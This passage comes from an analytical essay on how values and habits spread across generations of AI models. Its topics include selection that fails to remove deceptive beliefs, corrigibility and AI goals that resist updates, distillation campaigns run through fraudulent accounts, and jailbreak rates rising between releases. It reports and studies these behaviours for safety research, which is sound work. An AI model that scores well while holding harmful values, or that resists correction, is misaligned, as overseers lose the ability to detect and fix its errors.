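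Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: beneficial beliefs that score well, nearly neutral ones that score slightly above zero, and harmful ones that on average score as well as the beneficial ones. When 10% of the beliefs came from the harmful cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%.

These two figures can't be compared directly, because the 10% counts beliefs from one cluster, while the 32% counts every harmful belief that scores well, including those from the edges of the other two clusters. If beliefs scattered around each cluster's centre with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 90% came equally from the two remaining clusters, about 26% would already count as deceptive by the second measure at the start. The share could then have risen from 26% to 32% rather than tripled, though selection would still have failed to remove harmful beliefs.

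The test also cannot distinguish harmful beliefs from beneficial ones, because the set-up gives both clusters equally good scores. Some real faults may likewise leave a model's score unchanged, but others would eventually lower it. In the set-up, beliefs also act independently, their values stay fixed in most versions, and no developer withdraws a model after it has done harm. Eicher acknowledges several of these simplifications.

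When Eicher added mutations, which replace some inherited beliefs with random ones, strong selection raised test scores from about 0.70 to 0.96 while true value stayed slightly negative. Gradually improving the test's correlation with true value reduced deceptive beliefs by 4.4 points but lowered scores. On its own, updating the test's questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, cutting deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so the simulation does not show whether all three were necessary.

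### Competition or correction

Even if neither users nor tests reliably select for good values, something else might keep a lineage's values from drifting. The economist Robin Hanson suggests competition, and Paul Christiano suggests the AI systems' own willingness to accept correction.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that human cultures have lost much of what used to keep their norms adaptive. Compared with a few centuries ago, norms change faster within cultures, fewer cultures die out, and the remaining ones are more alike. Hanson suspects that norms are now drifting away from what helps a society survive, and gives falling fertility as an example.

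Digital minds made in our image might inherit the same problem, but Hanson expects selection among them to be much stronger. People could copy these minds so quickly that the minds' wages fell to subsistence level, and groups with harmful norms would then fail, as many human groups once did. Cheap communication would make cultures more alike, but variety might increase if groups handled the transition to digital minds differently. Hanson sees no reason to expect less drift within each culture. Strict human control could prevent digital minds from forming separate cultures, which Hanson considers a neglected downside of AI safety.

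Hanson judges norms by how adaptive they are, but norms that help a group survive competition need not be good for people. In the breeder's terms, stronger selection moves norms faster towards whatever competition rewards. Pilgrim and colleagues saw a small example of this in their market for arithmetic answers, where charging agents for every word made them profitable but nearly useless. Hanson accepts that the values of digital minds may change as much as human values would have changed anyway, so his disagreement with most safety researchers is partly about which outcomes are acceptable.

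Corrigible systems help people correct them and do not resist being changed or switched off. Christiano argued in 2017 that such a system would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if its own picture of those preferences were slightly wrong. Each generation would then help repair the errors of the last. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, instead of along a balance beam.

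Suppose copying adds an error of 0.02 per generation. Without repair, the total reaches 0.20 after ten generations and keeps growing. If each generation also removes a fifth of the error it inherits, the total levels off at 0.10. But if a system stopped cooperating with repair once its error passed 0.08, the lineage would cross that point in the eighth generation, and the error would then grow unchecked.

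Systems may also be uncooperative from the start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, since a changed AI would pursue the current goal less well. The paper proposes a way to make nearly any goal accept updates without losing performance. If this works in practice, developers could build in the willingness to accept updates that Christiano's argument requires.

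*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) raises a different objection, that people and AI systems can repair only the errors they can detect. The essay compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders find and fix leaks and poor steering, but they learn little about how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, developers test an AI while it has little control over events, but its goals may change after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about what it wants. An honest AI could report the faults it had noticed, but it too would be guessing about those future conditions.

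According to the essay, training makes this worse, because examples that remove a visible fault may leave its cause in place. This concern is consistent with Anthropic's finding that training directly on fictional dilemmas did not improve behaviour in broader audits. In the calculation above, errors that testing cannot reveal are never repaired, so they accumulate without limit.

The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, which is more than its evidence supports. The estimate comes from imagining hidden faults in various designs, which the essay acknowledges could overestimate the risk. Still, it points out that Christiano's argument depends on developers being able to find errors faster than new ones arise, including errors that matter only in unfamiliar situations.

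### When accurate copying protects values

Accurate copying reduces the second term of the Price equation, so a lineage's values depend more on where they started and on selection. This protects good values when selection is weak or favours them. If a developer trains a model to be honest and the filter for later training data checks only arithmetic, inaccurate copying is one of the main threats to that honesty.

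Accurate copying also preserves a bad value that a developer failed to notice, whether it came from visible text or through subliminal learning. It can make the value harder to remove, because accurate copies differ less from one another. Suppose a value is 0.3 too high and a judge's agreement with it is −0.5. If the spread is 0.2, the value falls by 0.1 per generation and reaches the right level in three generations. If the spread is only 0.05, this takes 12. The developer could restore variety by adding answers from other models, but would first have to discover the problem.

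Accurate copying also passes on the full effect of a bad judge. With a heritability of 1, a judge that shifts a value by 0.05 per generation moves it by 0.5 in ten generations. With a heritability of 0.4, the same judge moves it by only 0.2, but useful improvements shrink by the same proportion.

Values can also become outdated, like the addresses in Le's experiments. If people change their minds about how an AI should behave, such as how much it should do without asking, a perfect copy of an earlier model will still behave the old way. Accurate copying matters most for the willingness to accept correction, because a lineage that loses that willingness may resist attempts to fix all its other errors.

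## Evidence from deployed models

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a trait spreading through a commercial lineage is the use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this became more common over successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

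OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, and proposed this loop:

1. A reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style favoured answers with creature metaphors.
2. Reinforcement learning made such answers more common, even in conversations without the Nerdy prompt.
3. Some of the model's answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Training on these examples strengthened the habit.

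The evidence is better for the start of the loop than for the end.

| What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|
| Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | The habit was connected with this personality |
| The Nerdy reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets checked | The reward encouraged the habit |
| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit spread beyond the personality |
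| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins | Reused answers strengthened the habit |

The figures in the first row mean that Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. The check on the reward suggests that training contributed too, because a reward unaffected by creatures would have favoured them in only about half of the datasets. The parallel rise in responses without the prompt is good evidence that the habit spread within a model, though it remained much rarer in those responses.

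It is less certain that the habit passed from one model to the next through text. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused answers could explain this, but the same reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. Separating the two explanations would require comparing GPT-5.5 with a version trained without the creature examples, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

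OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the start of the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Employees and users noticed this habit because the words are unusual, and OpenAI could measure it by counting them. A slow rise in deference to users would be harder to notice and trace.

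### Distillation between companies

The goblins stayed within one company's models, but companies also train on one another's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation from American models had grown from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

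In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. Many academic experiments on self-training start from Qwen models, so the model they treat as the first generation may already have learned from other models' text.

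Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for unauthorised distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The smallest campaign collected several times as many answers as the 20,000 that Conmy used to pass political censorship from Qwen to Llama. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

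DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, so Claude's judgement could influence DeepSeek's models even where they never trained on its text. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites its findings to support restrictions on chip exports to China. But it could examine the accounts and requests directly, so its evidence about the traffic is stronger than an outsider's guess.

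OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek had distilled its models without permission, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If both accusations are right, American and Chinese models learn from each other's outputs and don't form separate national lineages.

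Developers also distil their own models, which Anthropic describes as routine among leading laboratories. Accounts differ on how much distillation contributes to capability, and neither of the two cited here includes a measurement. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

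### Finding the teacher from the student

Outsiders can sometimes identify a model's teacher without seeing its training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The researchers measure how well each version predicts text from several possible teachers, then look for the teacher whose text shows the largest improvement in prediction from the earlier version to the later one.

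Suppose the earlier version has a loss of 2.0 on teacher A's text and 1.2 on teacher B's, where a lower loss means better prediction, and the later version has losses of 1.5 and 1.1. The later version still predicts B's text better, perhaps because B writes simply. But the method picks A, because the loss fell by 0.5 on A's text and by only 0.1 on B's.

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 students they had distilled themselves, with four candidate teachers for each, and it identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version, choosing the teacher whose text the student predicted best did no better than chance for one teacher and failed every time for the other two. They also found that o1 and o3 use unusual Unicode characters particularly often, and that this pattern persists in students trained on their outputs.

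The method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. This is evidence of a link, but two models may also resemble each other because both learned from a third. Rawat and colleagues call modern lineages "deeply entangled" and suspect that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. Their method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, and it requires the probabilities each model assigns to text, which companies often keep private.

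*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) addresses the risk of falsely accusing a model of distillation. It trains comparison models, some on a teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers, to estimate how often an independent model would resemble the teacher by chance. In a small test with one teacher, the method detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level. Neither method measures how much a student gained from its teacher.

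### Model-written text on the web

Models also learn from one another when developers train them on web pages that contain other models' text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million Common Crawl pages dating from 2019 to 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

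AI detectors make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag has to be corrected to estimate the share that contains AI text. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 26% of all pages, the true share is (0.26 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 25%. Visokay and colleagues extended this correction by using two detectors, letting error rates vary by language and type of page, and estimating the false-alarm rate from pages collected before AI text became common.

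AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less AI text. The estimate counts pages rather than words, and an AI-edited page may still contain facts that a person found.

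Most old pages stay online, as Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their argument against catastrophic collapse. Nearly all pages from before 2022 are human-written, so the overall share of AI text understates how much there is about recent events. Visokay and colleagues cite research by Graphite, which found that the share of AI text among new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising even when the share among new pages is level, because the new pages add to the older, mostly human-written ones. If half of all new pages contained AI text, for example, the overall share would slowly approach half.

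### Comparing one release with the next

If models inherit traits from one another, successive releases might show a trend. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts to two generations of four model families. Experienced testers had written the prompts to elicit harmful answers, and half of the prompts included images. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded.

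| Older and newer model | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 4% → 26% | 7% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% → 20% | under 3% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 72% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 32% → 34% | 36% → 35% |

The paper's summary figures do not match these rates. They give overall changes of +8 for GPT, +10 for Claude, −7 for Pixtral and −5 for Qwen. Both sets show GPT and Claude becoming easier to misuse and Pixtral harder, but the size of the changes is uncertain, as is the direction for Qwen. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. Developers may have wanted fewer refusals, in which case some of the change was a side effect of a deliberate decision. Ford and colleagues saw only the models' answers and say they cannot attribute the differences to particular causes.

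In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They scored people and models on ten values, such as security, tradition and stimulation, and asked each model 150,000 questions. They report that answers became more concentrated over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama, though their measurements for individual models show this less clearly.

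| Model | Distance from the human average | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The spread grew across the three GPT models and hardly changed between the two Qwen models, which does not fit a steady narrowing. Qwen moved closer to the human average, while GPT-5 stayed about as far from it as GPT-4o. For comparison, the average distance between people is 0.53.

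Instruction tuning shifted the values of every model family tested, but in different directions. It moved Qwen's values almost directly towards the human reference. It moved the values of earlier Llama models in a substantially different direction, though this deviation had shrunk by Llama 3.1. A lineage's values can therefore change direction when its developer changes the tuning data, even if later models inherit a lot from earlier ones.

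Measurement error makes small changes between releases hard to interpret. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews several comparisons of releases and finds that none states the smallest change it could detect. In one of them, the same version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, so a difference of a few points between releases could be noise.

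Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change. When up to three-quarters of the medical advice used to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B was harmful, the model did about as well on test questions as a version trained only on correct advice. But with reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If an older release answers directly and its successor reasons first, someone comparing the two could therefore mistake the effect of reasoning for a change in values.

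### Why a trend does not prove inheritance

Two model releases usually differ in size, pretraining data, tuning data, rewards and the developer's policy on what to refuse. If their values are similar, the newer model may have learned from the older one's text, or both may have learned from the same human text and the same instructions to raters. If their values differ, copying may have distorted a trait, or the developer may have changed it on purpose.

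Similarity between different companies' models is just as ambiguous. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that advanced models from different developers cluster together, away from any human population. They attribute this to pretraining text and to training that rewards socially approved answers, but distillation would produce the same pattern. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning does not separate these explanations either, because other models may have written part of the tuning data.

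Comparisons within one training process are more informative. OpenAI could compare answers with and without the Nerdy prompt while the same model was training. Google DeepMind went further with Gemini's habits, keeping the prompts the same and changing only which model wrote the answers. Such tests require access to the training process, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models.

### Jumps in capability

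Capability records raise a similar problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software, and described the model as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

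The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

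Epoch AI's result is good evidence of a break from the past trend in exploiting flaws. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving fast. It is less clear whether progress jumped once or also sped up afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) redrew the evaluation group METR's graph of Anthropic's capability index and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. The graph has few points, so other combinations may fit too.

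None of this identifies learning from model-written text as the cause. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos is in line with earlier progress, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. On this account, the jump came mainly from size. In Epoch AI's data, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at these tasks as GPT-5.5, and the April version was much better, so much of the lead appeared late in the model's development. Only Anthropic could check what the model was trained on during that time.

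### Models that help to build their successors

A model can also improve its successors by helping people with AI research, without writing any of the successors' training text. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. The agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

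In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) found that the agents succeeded unaided at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

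A doubling in seven months is fast, but two dates are not enough to tell whether the rise was sudden. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data with forecasts of the longest task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The forecasts, which were extrapolated from benchmarks, predicted a length 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work, and much faster growth from June to October. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a jump on a benchmark need not produce an equal jump in research.

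If agents speed up research, gains can lead to further gains, as in the stock model with feedback. But the feedback comes from better code, experiments and algorithms, not from a student copying a teacher. OpenAI also warns that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025 and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as the number of experiments.

### What it would take to identify the cause

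A developer could measure how much model-written text contributes to a new model by training several versions that differ only in their data and computing power. The scores in this example are made up.

| | Human-written data only | Model-written data added |
|---|---|---|
| Old computing budget | 40 | 48 |
| Larger computing budget | 50 | 65 |

The full gain is 25 points. Model-written text adds 8 points with the old budget and 15 with the larger one, so the two inputs work better together. Distillation's share of the gain therefore depends on the budget, and anyone who gives a percentage has to state which budget they assume.

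A fair test would also have to count the computing power spent on writing and checking the synthetic data. The version trained without model-written text should get as much additional data, from people or another outside source. Otherwise, a benefit of more data could be mistaken for a benefit of learning from a model. Both versions would also need the same algorithms and starting weights.

Even a clear benefit would not by itself be cumulative culture. The developer could test how much a verifier contributes by keeping the same checks and changing which model writes the answers. To look for a ratchet, the developer would have to repeat the experiment over several generations. It would also have to give the first model many attempts at the same problems, to rule out amplification of abilities that model already had.

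Such experiments would be expensive with the largest models, but developers could run them with smaller ones and check whether the results change with size. Unplanned changes in training are a poor substitute, because developers tend to adjust other inputs even when one falls sharply. In August 2026, new security rules at OpenAI cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the reduction.
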